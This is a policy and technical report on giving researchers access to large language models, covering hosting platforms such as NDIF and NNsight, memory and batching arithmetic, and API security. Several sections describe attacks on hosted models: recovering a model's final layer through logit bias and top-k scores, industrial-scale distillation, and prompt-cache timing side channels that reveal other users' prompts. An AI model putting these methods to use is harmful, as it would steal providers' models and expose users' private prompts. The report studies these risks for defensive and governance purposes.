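The table shows the minimum access a researcher needs to do a useful version of each task. It draws mainly on Casper and colleagues' list of audit techniques and on Bucknall and Trager's findings. The boundaries are partly a matter of judgment, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* treats it as an open question which methods each level of access allows.

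| Research task | Least access needed | What more access would add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for biased answers | Sending many prompts automatically and reading the replies | Token probabilities reveal small shifts; activations help show what the model has registered about the user |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | The same, with permission to send harmful prompts | Control of the raw text, filters that can be turned off, and gradients to guide the search |
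| Interpretability | Reading activations, and for many experiments changing them | Gradients and weights |
| Studying the effects of fine-tuning | A service that trains the model on the researcher's data and hosts the result | Control over what the training rewards, and details of the method |
| Reproducing a result | The access the original study had, to the same version with the same settings | A copy of the weights, which removes dependence on the host |

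A commercial API can support simple bias tests and some red-teaming, if the researcher can afford enough requests and the company's terms allow the work. Companies can also let researchers fine-tune a model without handing over its weights. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that researchers can also work without the weights on a "base model", the version before a developer turns it into an assistant. Interpretability research is the hardest to do through companies' APIs, so a public platform with a limited budget would probably add the most by hosting open-weight models and exposing their internals.

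### Fixed model versions

Reproducing a result requires the model to stay the same, whatever the depth of access. Suppose a researcher sends a model 1,000 questions in a man's voice in March and the same 1,000 in a woman's voice in April. If the company updates the model in between, any difference in the answers could come from the update. The researcher could avoid this by mixing the two sets of questions together, but anyone who repeated the study a year later and got a different result still couldn't tell whether the first study was wrong or the model had changed. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees described complaints that OpenAI had swapped models partway through people's analyses without telling them.

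To replicate a study of a model, a researcher needs the same setup as well as the same weights. The host may add instructions before each prompt, change a filter, alter the sampling settings or compress the weights to save memory, and any of these can change the answers. A platform that promises a fixed version should record all of these changes. Even then, a model's wording is usually partly random, so a researcher repeating the study should compare rates over many replies and not expect the same sentences.

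Researchers also need old versions of models, and a record of how they are related to new ones, so that they can compare them. Bucknall and Trager quote a team that wanted to measure the effect of training models to follow instructions. Although OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT were both available, the team left them out of one experiment because it couldn't tell whether that training was the only difference between them.

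A company may keep changing a model during the 20 business days of pre-release testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may therefore test a version too different from the one the public gets.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* observes that developers often make older models unavailable. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that companies provide clear and stable versions, and that policymakers create an independently run access program for researchers. A public platform doesn't have to keep every old open-weight model running, since it can load a stored file when somebody needs it. For a company's model, the platform could ask the company for a guaranteed retirement date before awarding access, so that researchers know how long they have to finish a study and let someone else repeat it.

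## How many researchers can share one copy of a large model

The machines that run large open-weight models are so expensive that a public host has to share each one among many researchers. How many can share a machine depends on how much memory the model leaves free and whether the machine can run different people's experiments at the same time without mixing them up.

### Memory for weights and conversations

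The weights of Llama 3 405B (also called Llama 3.1 405B) take up 810 GB, which is too much for a server with eight H100s. Nvidia's later H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB and can hold the whole model with 318 GB to spare.

Users' requests have to fit in the spare memory. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes keys and values for every token, two sets of numbers that the model uses when it processes later tokens. Recomputing them for the whole text at every new token would be very slow, so the server stores them in a key-value cache, and every conversation needs its own.

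The size of the cache follows from the model's design. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 405B model has 126 layers with eight sets of keys and values in each, and a key or value in one set is 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, each token needs:

2 (key and value) × 126 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes

This is about half a megabyte per token, so 318 GB has room for about 616,000 tokens. The last row of the table shows roughly the longest text the model accepts.

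| Tokens in each conversation | Cache for each conversation | Conversations that fit in 318 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.0 GB | 308 |
| 8,000 | 4.1 GB | 77 |
| 32,000 | 16.5 GB | 19 |
| 128,000 | 66.1 GB | 4 |

The same machine could therefore hold the conversations of about 300 people asking short questions, or of four people working through very long documents. Both figures are upper limits because the server's software and intermediate results also need memory.

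Compressing the weights leaves more memory for users. At four bits each, Llama's weights take up 202.5 GB, leaving about 925 GB. Brookhaven National Laboratory runs a shared service on a single 40 GB GPU, mostly with models compressed to four bits, and queues requests when the service reaches its limit. But a compressed model is better suited to helping with code than to research on how the original model works.

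### Batching

A hundred users don't make a shared model a hundred times slower, because serving a single user leaves the parts of the GPU that do the arithmetic idle most of the time. To produce one token, the GPUs have to read all 810 GB of Llama's weights from memory. Nvidia gives the H200's memory speed as 4.8 terabytes per second, so eight H200s need at least 21 milliseconds for each read. A single user could therefore get at most about 47 tokens per second.

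Batching uses the waiting time. Once the GPUs have read a weight, they apply it to many users' tokens before reading the next. Suppose 100 people each have a conversation of 2,000 tokens. To generate one new token for each person, the server reads the weights once and 103 GB of cached keys and values, which takes about 24 milliseconds in total. Each person then gets 42 tokens per second instead of 47, while the server's total output rises from 47 to about 4,200 tokens per second. Real servers are slower because the GPUs also have to exchange results, and eventually the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the saving is smaller at first because different users' tokens need different experts, so the server has to read more of the model.

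If ten research groups each ran their own copy of Llama, they would need 80 H200s to store the same 810 GB ten times, whereas one shared copy needs eight. Each separate copy would also be idle whenever its group was reading results or asleep. The advantage of sharing shrinks if the groups want different models, or if they all need the model at once because they have the same conference deadline.

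Fine-tuning is harder to share. Ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient for every weight, which would take another 810 GB at two bytes each, and it would change the model for all the other users. LoRA needs less memory because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point to systems such as S-LoRA and Punica, which serve many users' additional weights alongside one shared model.

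### Sharing a model that people want to alter

In 2024, commercial-style serving software such as vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM could already share a model among many users, but gave them only black-box access. Black-box access makes sharing simple because everybody runs the same calculation on different text, so one person's prompt shouldn't affect another person's answer. Interpretability researchers, however, want to change the calculation itself. If one of them sets a layer's output to zero in a shared copy, everyone else in the batch will get nonsense unless the software confines the change to that researcher's text.

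Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, lets researchers run whatever code they like inside a model on a remote cluster. It avoids the problem by giving each user a separate copy of the model, since such code could interfere with other people's work. This may be reasonable for a company with plenty of chips and few researchers, but a public platform would again face the cost of running ten copies for ten groups.

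In Petals, volunteers each host some of a model's layers on their own computers, and a request passes from one computer to the next. Researchers who want to change the model's intermediate values have them sent to their own machine, alter them there and send them back. Nobody's code runs on anybody else's computer, but the values have to cross the internet twice for each change.

NDIF, which began with a $9 million NSF award to Northeastern University, keeps the experiment on the server and shares the model anyway. Researchers write their experiments in NNsight, a free Python library from the same team. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, an experiment goes through these steps:

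1. NNsight loads an outline of the model, without its weights, on the researcher's computer. The researcher writes code that refers to parts of the model as if it were all there.
2. NNsight doesn't run the code. It records each operation and what the operation depends on, which produces an "intervention graph". It can check at this point that the sizes of the values match.
3. It sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. If the model is split across several machines, every machine receives the whole graph.
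4. NDIF runs the model on the researcher's prompt and carries out the researcher's operations at the right points along the way, which the designers call interleaving.
5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked with a save command.

In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in a middle layer to 10, at the last word only. This inverts the meaning of the output, so the model continues with something like "lie" instead of "truth". The change takes three lines of NNsight code, and adding `remote=True` to one of them sends the experiment to NDIF.

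### The intervention graph

A model's run is itself a graph. It has a set of values V and a set of operations A, with arrows that show which values go into each operation and which value comes out. The experiment is a smaller graph with its own values V′ and operations A′. Two kinds of arrow join them:

- a getter takes a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations, so getters are pairs in V × A′;
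- a setter takes one of the researcher's values back to an operation in the model, so setters are pairs in V′ × A.

In the example, a getter fetches the layer's neuron values, the researcher's operation changes three of them to 10, and a setter passes the result to the model's next operation.

The combined graph must not contain a loop, or the server would have no order in which to run it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues require that, for every getter from a model value v to a researcher's operation a′ and every setter from a researcher's value v′ to a model operation a, there is no path from a to v, or from v′ to a′. So a researcher can't read a value at layer 10 and use it to change layer 5 in the same run, because the value at layer 10 depends on layer 5. The researcher can instead save the value in one run and insert it in the next.

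Taken literally, the condition is stricter than necessary. Changing layer 5 and then reading layer 10 creates a path from setter to getter, but it creates a loop only if the value from layer 10 is also used to make the change. Changing an early layer and reading a later one is common, and NDIF's introductory example for the library does this by zeroing the early layer.

The graph also protected users from one another. Its changes applied only to the values in one run and did not affect the model for other users. Researchers who wanted to alter weights worked on a copy. NNsight also covered a fixed set of 217 basic operations on arrays of numbers, so a graph could do much less than an arbitrary program.

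The amount of data each researcher saves affects everyone's speed. One layer's output in Llama 3 405B is 16,384 numbers per token, or about 33 kilobytes, and all 126 layers come to 4.1 megabytes. Saving every layer's output for 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens produces 83 GB, which would take 23 minutes to download at 60 megabytes per second. If the researcher only wants to know how much more likely "lie" became, the server can calculate that and return 1,000 numbers, one per prompt. David Bau, who leads NDIF, suggested in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) that small downloads have a second benefit, because a host could cap outgoing data so tightly that copying a large private model would take many months.

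### Speed tests

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested the system on activation patching, a standard experiment in which researchers copy an internal value from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Each test used 32 unfinished sentences that the model has to complete with the name of the person receiving something, such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to". The sample size was 128.

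The first test compared NNsight with three other libraries on a local machine, without NDIF. With Llama 3.1 8B, patching took 0.335 seconds in NNsight and between 0.332 and 0.352 seconds in the others. Loading the model took 6.0 seconds in NNsight, about the same as in two of the libraries, and 20.6 seconds in the third, TransformerLens. Researchers therefore give up little speed by using NNsight.

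The next test compared a dedicated machine with NDIF, using Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion weights. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size on the dedicated machine but was close to zero on NDIF, which had loaded the models beforehand. Sending the experiment over the network added about the same delay for every model. NDIF was faster overall for models with 3 billion weights or more.

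The gain presumably comes from not having to load the model, since a network connection can't make the same hardware calculate faster. It therefore depends on how many experiments a researcher runs each time they load the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, loading took as long as 18 patching runs. A researcher who runs one experiment and then thinks about it for an hour avoids most of the waiting by using NDIF, but one who loads a model in the morning and runs thousands of experiments saves very little and has to wait for the network every time the code sends a new request. The comparison hardly matters for researchers who have no machine that can load the model.

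The comparison with Petals used private installations of both systems on a server with one GPU and a network connection of about 60 megabytes per second. Both took about the same time to run a model normally, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. Petals had to send intermediate values to the user and back, while NDIF did the patching on the server and returned only the result. With a model as wide as Llama 3 405B, 32 sentences of 20 tokens would require sending 21 megabytes each way, which would take about 0.7 seconds for the round trip. The test is a fair comparison of the two designs, but it is little evidence of how Petals performs as a volunteer network, where requests pass through many people's computers, any of which may be slow or switch off.

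Repeating the tests made the timings precise, but the largest model tested was about a sixth the size of Llama 3 405B. None of these comparisons tested the service under heavy demand from many people at once, which is what the operators of a public platform would most need to know about.

### Taking turns

A server can share a model by putting several people's requests into one batch, as in the earlier calculation, or by keeping one copy loaded and letting people take turns. Taking turns works well if the jobs are short, and NDIF's *The Fabric* describes jobs that last as little as a fraction of a second.

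Suppose each researcher sends a job every minute on average, at random times, and each job takes two seconds. The server can keep up only if fewer than 30 researchers are active. The standard formula for such queues gives an average wait of one second with 15 researchers and nine seconds with 27. Many more people could hold accounts, because most of them wouldn't be working at any given moment. But a single ten-minute job, such as training a small classifier on activations, would hold up every job behind it unless the operator set limits.

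*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European pilot that provides some evidence from real users. The team ran NDIF's software at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany between May 12 and June 25, 2025, using eight GPUs with 48 GB each and processing requests in order of arrival. They chose 16 researchers from 29 applicants, partly for their high computing needs.

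Three models took up all eight GPUs. GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights, had one, an 8-billion-weight model had two, and a 70-billion-weight model had five. The software couldn't put two models on the same GPU, so no other model could use the spare memory. At two bytes per weight, the three models needed about 157 GB of the 384 GB available. Serving users takes some of the remaining memory, but GPT-2's users would hardly need the 47 GB left on its GPU. The pilot's organizers also had to find out by trial and error how many GPUs each model needed.

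Requests rose from a handful a day in mid-May to more than 700 on the busiest day in late June. The service handled most of them, although models sometimes froze, and spreading a model over several GPUs occasionally caused crashes. Some users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations. Seven hundred requests a day averages about one every two minutes, or one every 41 seconds if they all came within eight working hours. The pilot showed that a small university could run the service for a group of colleagues, but the load was far too light to test how well researchers can share one copy of a model.

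The people who gave feedback liked it. About half thought it had saved them 10–30% of their time, a third 30–50%, and one person more than 50%. These proportions would fit six answers, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants responded.

The pilot also gives some evidence on whether interpretability researchers would study larger models if they could. Participants had free access to a 70-billion-weight model but mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-weight model. They may have been testing their methods on a faster model or avoiding the one most likely to crash, and six weeks left little time to start a new project. Still, several asked for small recent models as well as larger ones. A host should probably not assume that its biggest model will be its most popular.

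The attempt to run eDIF on an existing supercomputer may be more useful to governments. Friedrich-Alexander University lent the team eight AMD GPUs with 192 GB each, enough to host Llama 4 Maverick. Moving the software from Nvidia's chips to AMD's required only minor changes. The supercomputer's rules were a bigger obstacle. They prohibited Docker, the packaging system NDIF's software relied on, because it can give users control of the whole machine. They also limited how long each computing session could last, whereas a hosted model has to stay on. Brookhaven has the same problem. If a session ends while people are using its service, the software requests another, and users have to wait for it to start. A country that already owns a suitable supercomputer may therefore need to set part of it aside for hosting or change how it schedules jobs.

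### From graphs to users' code

NNsight no longer works quite as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described. Version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight* captures the text of the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread, a sequence of instructions that can pause while others continue. When the code requests a layer's output, the thread waits until the model reaches that layer. NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide* sums up the change as "Your code runs directly". The rule against going backwards remains, but it is simpler. Within a block of code, researchers must request layers in the order the model runs them, so requesting layer 5 and then layer 2 causes an error.

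The change makes experiments easier to write. For example, a researcher can use an ordinary "if" statement to alter a layer only when its values exceed a threshold. The change also means that requests to NDIF carry code. In January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) updated the library to send users' functions as source code, so the user and the server no longer need the same version of Python. The update also lets researchers send modules they have written themselves.

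This weakens the original argument for safe sharing, and brings NDIF closer to the design that its creators criticized in Garçon. It is fairly easy to check that a graph contains only permitted operations. Unless something stops it, a Python program can also read files, open network connections, fill up the memory or look at other data in the same process. NDIF has a whitelist of Python modules for remote use, which suggests that it restricts what submitted code can load. That would block the obvious attacks, but such whitelists are hard to make secure because Python code can often reach a forbidden function through an object it already has. Running each person's code in a separate process, with no network access and a cap on memory, would be safer. Anyone planning a similar service should find out which protections NDIF uses on its servers before admitting strangers, and certainly before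 hosting a company's private weights.

NDIF's current *nnsight* library can also run several prompts in one batch. An example in version 0.8.4, from November 2026, has one block of code for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another for a prompt about the Great Wall. The model processes both prompts together, but each block can access only its own. Version 0.6.2 also offered a kind of block that can access the whole batch, which is convenient when all the prompts belong to one researcher. A service that mixed different researchers' prompts would have to limit such a block to its owner's part of the batch.

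NNsight now works with vLLM too, so there is less of a trade-off between efficient serving software and access to internals than there was in 2024. The researcher's code is sent with the prompt, and vLLM's batching system tracks which part of the batch it applies to. If a layer is split across several GPUs, they exchange their parts so that the code can use the complete values, then split the result again. This exchange takes time, but only experiments that read or change those values need it. A host could therefore combine batching with deep access, and a test with many simultaneous experiments would show how much speed remains.

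### The models and machines available

NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. In mid-2026, NDIF had one server with eight H200s and six older servers with four A40s each, according to its *Cracking open AI's black box*. It listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", presumably meaning already loaded, and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek's R1 as "warm", presumably meaning they must be loaded before use. NDIF also deploys models on request, including checkpoints, which are intermediate versions saved during training. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell among the available models.

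Memory probably explains why the two largest models aren't always ready. R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB at one byte each, the format in which DeepSeek released most of them. Llama 3.1 405B needs another 810 GB, for a total of 1,481 GB, but the H200 server has only 1,128 GB. It can't serve one group that wants Llama and another that wants R1 at the same time, even if each sends only a few requests. Swapping models takes time, and everyone using the first one has to stop. A small host can therefore serve more people by persuading them to agree on a model than by speeding up its software.

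The best open-weight models are also now too big for the hardware. Even the heavily compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro does not fit on NDIF's largest server, and the full version would need five such servers just to hold its weights.

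## What users can extract from a hosted model or learn about each other

Researchers who use a hosted model receive its replies and sometimes its scores for possible next words, but not its weights. Security researchers have tested how much this output reveals about the model, and whether response times reveal anything about other users. Leaks about the model matter mainly when a platform offers a company's private model, but leaks between users matter on any shared model, even if the software keeps users' experiments apart, as NDIF's does.

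### How scores reveal a model's size

Before choosing the next token, a language model condenses the text so far into an internal vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Its final layer turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. In symbols, s = Wh, where h is the vector of d numbers, s is the list of v scores and W is the final layer's v × d table of weights. Each score is a weighted sum of the same d numbers, so the scores can't vary independently.

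An example model has a vocabulary of five words and an internal vector of two numbers, a and b. The table shows its scores for three prompts.

| Word | Formula for the score | a = 3, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 2 | a = 4, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | a | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| fish | a + b | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| bird | a − b | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| frog | 2a + b | 7 | 4 | 11 |

Someone who saw only the scores could notice that the third list is the sum of the first two. Every other list this model can produce is also a mixture of those two, so all its lists lie on a plane in five-dimensional space. Because two lists are enough to predict the rest, the observer can infer that the internal vector has two numbers. The same method works on a real model but requires thousands of lists.

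APIs usually return probabilities rather than raw scores. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that the same limit applies to probabilities.

An observer can work out the plane from the scores, but not which two numbers the model uses for a point's position on it. A model that stored a + b and a − b instead of a and b could produce the same scores with different weights. The observer can therefore recover the final layer only up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

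### Experiments on OpenAI's models

Commercial APIs returned only the few highest scores, but some also offered logit bias, which let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to ban a word. Researchers could combine the two features to work out the complete list of scores. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

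| OpenAI model | Length of internal vector | Cost of finding the length | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five lengths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team recovered the final layers of ada and babbage, then deleted the data. It did not try to recover the final layers of the other three models because it wanted to keep their weights secure.

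The final layer is a small part of a large model. In Llama 3 405B, it has about 2.1 billion weights (a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens times an internal vector of 16,384 numbers), or half a percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the other layers and no immediate practical use for the one they recovered. A competitor could still use the vector's length to make a rough estimate of the model's size.

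Finlayson and colleagues independently had the same idea and collected nearly 6,000 lists from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $1,000 by their estimate. The lists appeared to occupy between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. The team guessed that the true length was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the measurement up. But OpenAI didn't always choose powers of two, since babbage-002's length is 1,536. The team's guess that the model used about 7 billion weights at a time is even less certain.

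OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that APIs now commonly return no more than 20 probabilities. That paper measures a different risk, which is that users can get a model to reproduce protected text from its training data.

Later research has examined what the remaining scores reveal. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses them to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as the instructions a company places before a user's text. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) calculates how much remains unknown when an API returns only the top few scores. If the API returns properly scaled probabilities and the top 20 add up to 98%, only the other 2% is unknown. The paper separately evaluates how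 well a model's skills can be copied, because a less accurate reconstruction of the scores doesn't necessarily mean a less capable copy.

### Distillation

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without learning anything about its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers to many questions and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model has its own weights and may have a different design. Hiding scores doesn't prevent distillation, because the new model learns from the text that the service exists to provide.

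Developers often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the practice is disputed when a company distills a competitor's model against the terms of use. In a joint cybersecurity advisory published on September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing so. The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of the large open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

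According to the advisory, the companies disguised their requests by sending them through cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of proxies, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They used some requests to try to extract the models' written reasoning, which is especially useful for training.

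China's government rejected the accusation the next day. Its Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the accusation had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral method used worldwide. It accused Washington of double standards, saying that US companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. It also called US companies' geographic restrictions unfair terms. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance and strength".

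Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that neither ministry answered the allegations company by company. None of the six companies responded when The Next Web asked for comment for *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

The advisory is detailed, but some of its details seem inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of sources includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until late September 2025. Moonshot's alleged sources include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. These problems don't show that the main accusation is false. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of US models' output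 for training. This supports the claim that the practice is widespread, though not necessarily each allegation against the six.

How closely a copy matches the original is also uncertain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memorandum that such copies don't match the full capabilities of US models, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But he also warned in the memorandum that distillation lets developers leave out the original's safeguards.

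A research platform that forwards everyone's requests through one account would look much like the resellers in the advisory. The company hosting the model would see many varied requests and couldn't tell who sent them. It may therefore insist on knowing who each user is before it lets a platform resell or give away access.

### What response times reveal about other users

When a server has already processed the beginning of a prompt, it can reuse the cached keys and values instead of computing them again. The model gives the same answer, but the first word arrives sooner. If all users share the cache, a fast reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

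Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. In the main test, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters and another sent a prompt that matched the first 95% of it. The researchers compared the second account's response times with those for entirely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

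Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers, and seven of these shared a cache among all customers on at least one model. After the researchers told the providers, at least five made changes, such as separating different organizations' caches or updating their documentation.

Gu and colleagues could often tell from response times whether someone had sent a particular long prompt. They couldn't reconstruct an unknown prompt, because a single wrong token ends the match with the cached text and each guess also goes into the cache, which spoils later measurements. The timing differences also disappeared for very short prompts. The risk is greater when an attacker already knows most of the text. If a hospital project uses a published form and only the patient's name and diagnosis vary, an attacker could try likely combinations.

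Other studies report much more successful attacks. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) cites three attacks that reconstructed prompts with success rates of up to 100% on unprotected servers running vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. Gu and colleagues had already discounted one of these as a real-world threat because it ran without network delays, relied on knowledge of likely prompts and needed more than 200 measurements per token. Still, a public host shouldn't rely on these obstacles to stop attackers, especially since its users may work on the same campus network as the server.

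### Separating users' caches

Giving each user a separate cache stops this leak completely, because no user's requests can use text stored for another. Gu and colleagues expect little loss of speed, since different users rarely send prompts that begin with the same long text.

Prompts more often share a beginning in teaching and group research. Suppose 50 students ask Llama 3 405B questions about the same 8,000-token document. One shared copy of the document's keys and values takes 4.1 GB, but 50 separate copies take 206 GB, almost two thirds of the spare memory on a server with eight H200s. The host could give the whole class one cache and keep other groups out. Gu and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI already separated caches by organization for the chat models they tested.

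Some newer designs share more selectively. *CachePrune* (2026) proposes reusing only the parts of a prompt that aren't sensitive. Addagada's design separates users from the point where their prompts diverge, and keeps an estimated 93% of the caching benefit. But that estimate comes from a simulation, and the software has to identify private text correctly. *Mirage* (2026) notes that users also lose the speed benefit whenever the software marks their text as sensitive. For a research platform, separate caches for each project are simpler and probably good enough.

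A platform that forwards requests can accidentally undo a company's protections. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly and through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API. All three providers kept accounts separate when users connected directly. Cache sharing occurred between customers when requests went through OpenRouter's own account, because each provider treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one organization. It did not occur when customers sent requests through OpenRouter using their own accounts with the provider.

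The evidence was strongest for Groq, which reported in its replies how much text came from the cache, and for Fireworks, where the timing difference was clear. At OpenAI, 4.8% of requests from a different user showed sharing. This was well below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for detection, but random prompts shouldn't produce any matches. Fahey tested only one model from each provider.

GovAI's 2022 sketch of a single interface for platform-hosted and company-hosted models could have the same weakness. The platform could avoid it by getting separate credentials for each project, or by asking the company to keep a separate cache for each user it identifies.

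### Coarser outputs

A company can protect its model's design by returning fewer scores, adding noise to them or returning only text. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the scores of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $410 if the API returned the top five probabilities, and $16,384 if it returned none but still allowed logit bias. Hiding probabilities would therefore make the attack about 40 times more expensive but not prevent it. Removing logit bias would have stopped every method they knew of.

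These restrictions mainly obstruct research on small shifts in a model's behavior, since researchers would need many more replies to detect that the probability of an answer had changed from 50% to 52%. Removing logit bias also hampers experiments that steer the model towards certain words. Carlini and colleagues suggest letting users ban words but not adjust their scores, or letting them use either logit bias or probabilities in a request, but not both.

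Complete scores also help users check whether a company has changed its model or hidden prompt. Finlayson and colleagues showed with open-weight models that the space of possible scores can serve as a model's signature. If an API's scores change but their space stays the same, the company may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space changes too, the company has probably retrained or replaced the model. A researcher halfway through a study would want to know about such changes, which are harder to detect through an API that returns only text.

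None of this does much to prevent distillation. A company can hide the model's written reasoning, which makes the model's output less useful for training other models, but this also removes evidence that safety researchers use.

### Query limits

Limits on the number of queries work better against large-scale copying. Carlini and colleagues' method used up to 2 million queries to find the length of ada's internal vector and up to 40 million for the gpt-3.5 models. The bias study in GovAI's estimate used 10,000 queries. A cap of 100,000 would have allowed the study and stopped the attack, at least from a single account.

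The same is true of distillation on the scale that the US agencies allege. A billion tokens is enough for 2,500 of those bias studies if the replies are short, or about 50 if each reply is 2,000 tokens. A cap is less useful against someone who wants to copy one narrow skill, because that would probably take far fewer examples.

Caps mostly hurt studies that need many attempts, such as automated red-teaming, long agent tasks and searches for rare failures. Gu and colleagues' largest tests used about 34 million tokens each but cost less than $9. A strict token limit could therefore have blocked the research that led providers to fix their caches. A platform could start with a low limit and raise it for projects that explain why they need more.

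Attackers can get around limits by opening many accounts. To prevent this, a company has to compare requests across accounts, but Carlini and colleagues warn that keeping a combined record of those requests creates privacy risks.

### Monitoring

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that queries used to extract a model may look ordinary individually, even when they form an unusual pattern together. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for individual subscriptions with the traffic of a large business. They also want companies to share information, because someone who spreads requests across several providers may look harmless to each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started working together against distillation, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block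 Chinese Model Theft*.

Researchers can easily look like attackers. A new project may use its whole allowance in the first week, send thousands of nearly identical prompts or try to break a model's safeguards. If one user in 1,000 is distilling a model, even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of the others will flag about ten honest users for every real offender. Monitoring also leaves the host with records of unpublished research, which may include confidential data.

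The agencies' second recommendation, that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, could damage research more than blocking accounts would. The Next Web reports that the advice also covers informing legitimate researchers, but a company can't inform researchers it has mistaken for distillers. A blocked researcher can appeal, but one who unknowingly receives altered answers may publish false results about the model, which other scientists may then waste time trying to reproduce. A public platform should ask companies to block or warn its users openly and never alter their answers in secret.

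### Returning only computed summaries

A host can also do the analysis on its own machine and return only the result. For example, it could run 1,000 pairs of prompts and report the average change in the probability of an answer, but not the scores or activations behind it. If the host returns the activations, researchers can find the length of the model's internal vector just by counting the numbers in it.

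Returning only summaries gives less protection if users can define any calculation, because they can request one score at a time and rebuild the complete list. A fixed menu of averages reveals much less. Limiting the total amount of data returned, as Bau proposed to prevent users from copying weights, would help when users choose the calculations, but it is unlikely to hide a model's vector length, which is a very small piece of information.

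Summaries suit researchers who already know what they want to measure. They hinder exploratory work, in which researchers look through activations for unexpected patterns, and make errors in the data harder to notice. Researchers could still train a classifier on activations if they trained it on the server. But a summary can't replace the text of a conversation, so any study in which researchers need to read the model's replies would still produce material for distillation.

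### Whether vetted users change the risk

Vetting helps most against distillation. The campaigns the US agencies describe relied on fake accounts and intermediaries, which are much harder to use when a platform checks each person and project. A vetted researcher could still misuse the model or lose a password, but would struggle to extract billions of tokens unnoticed within a fixed allocation. Platforms that vet users can therefore offer generous limits to projects that need them.

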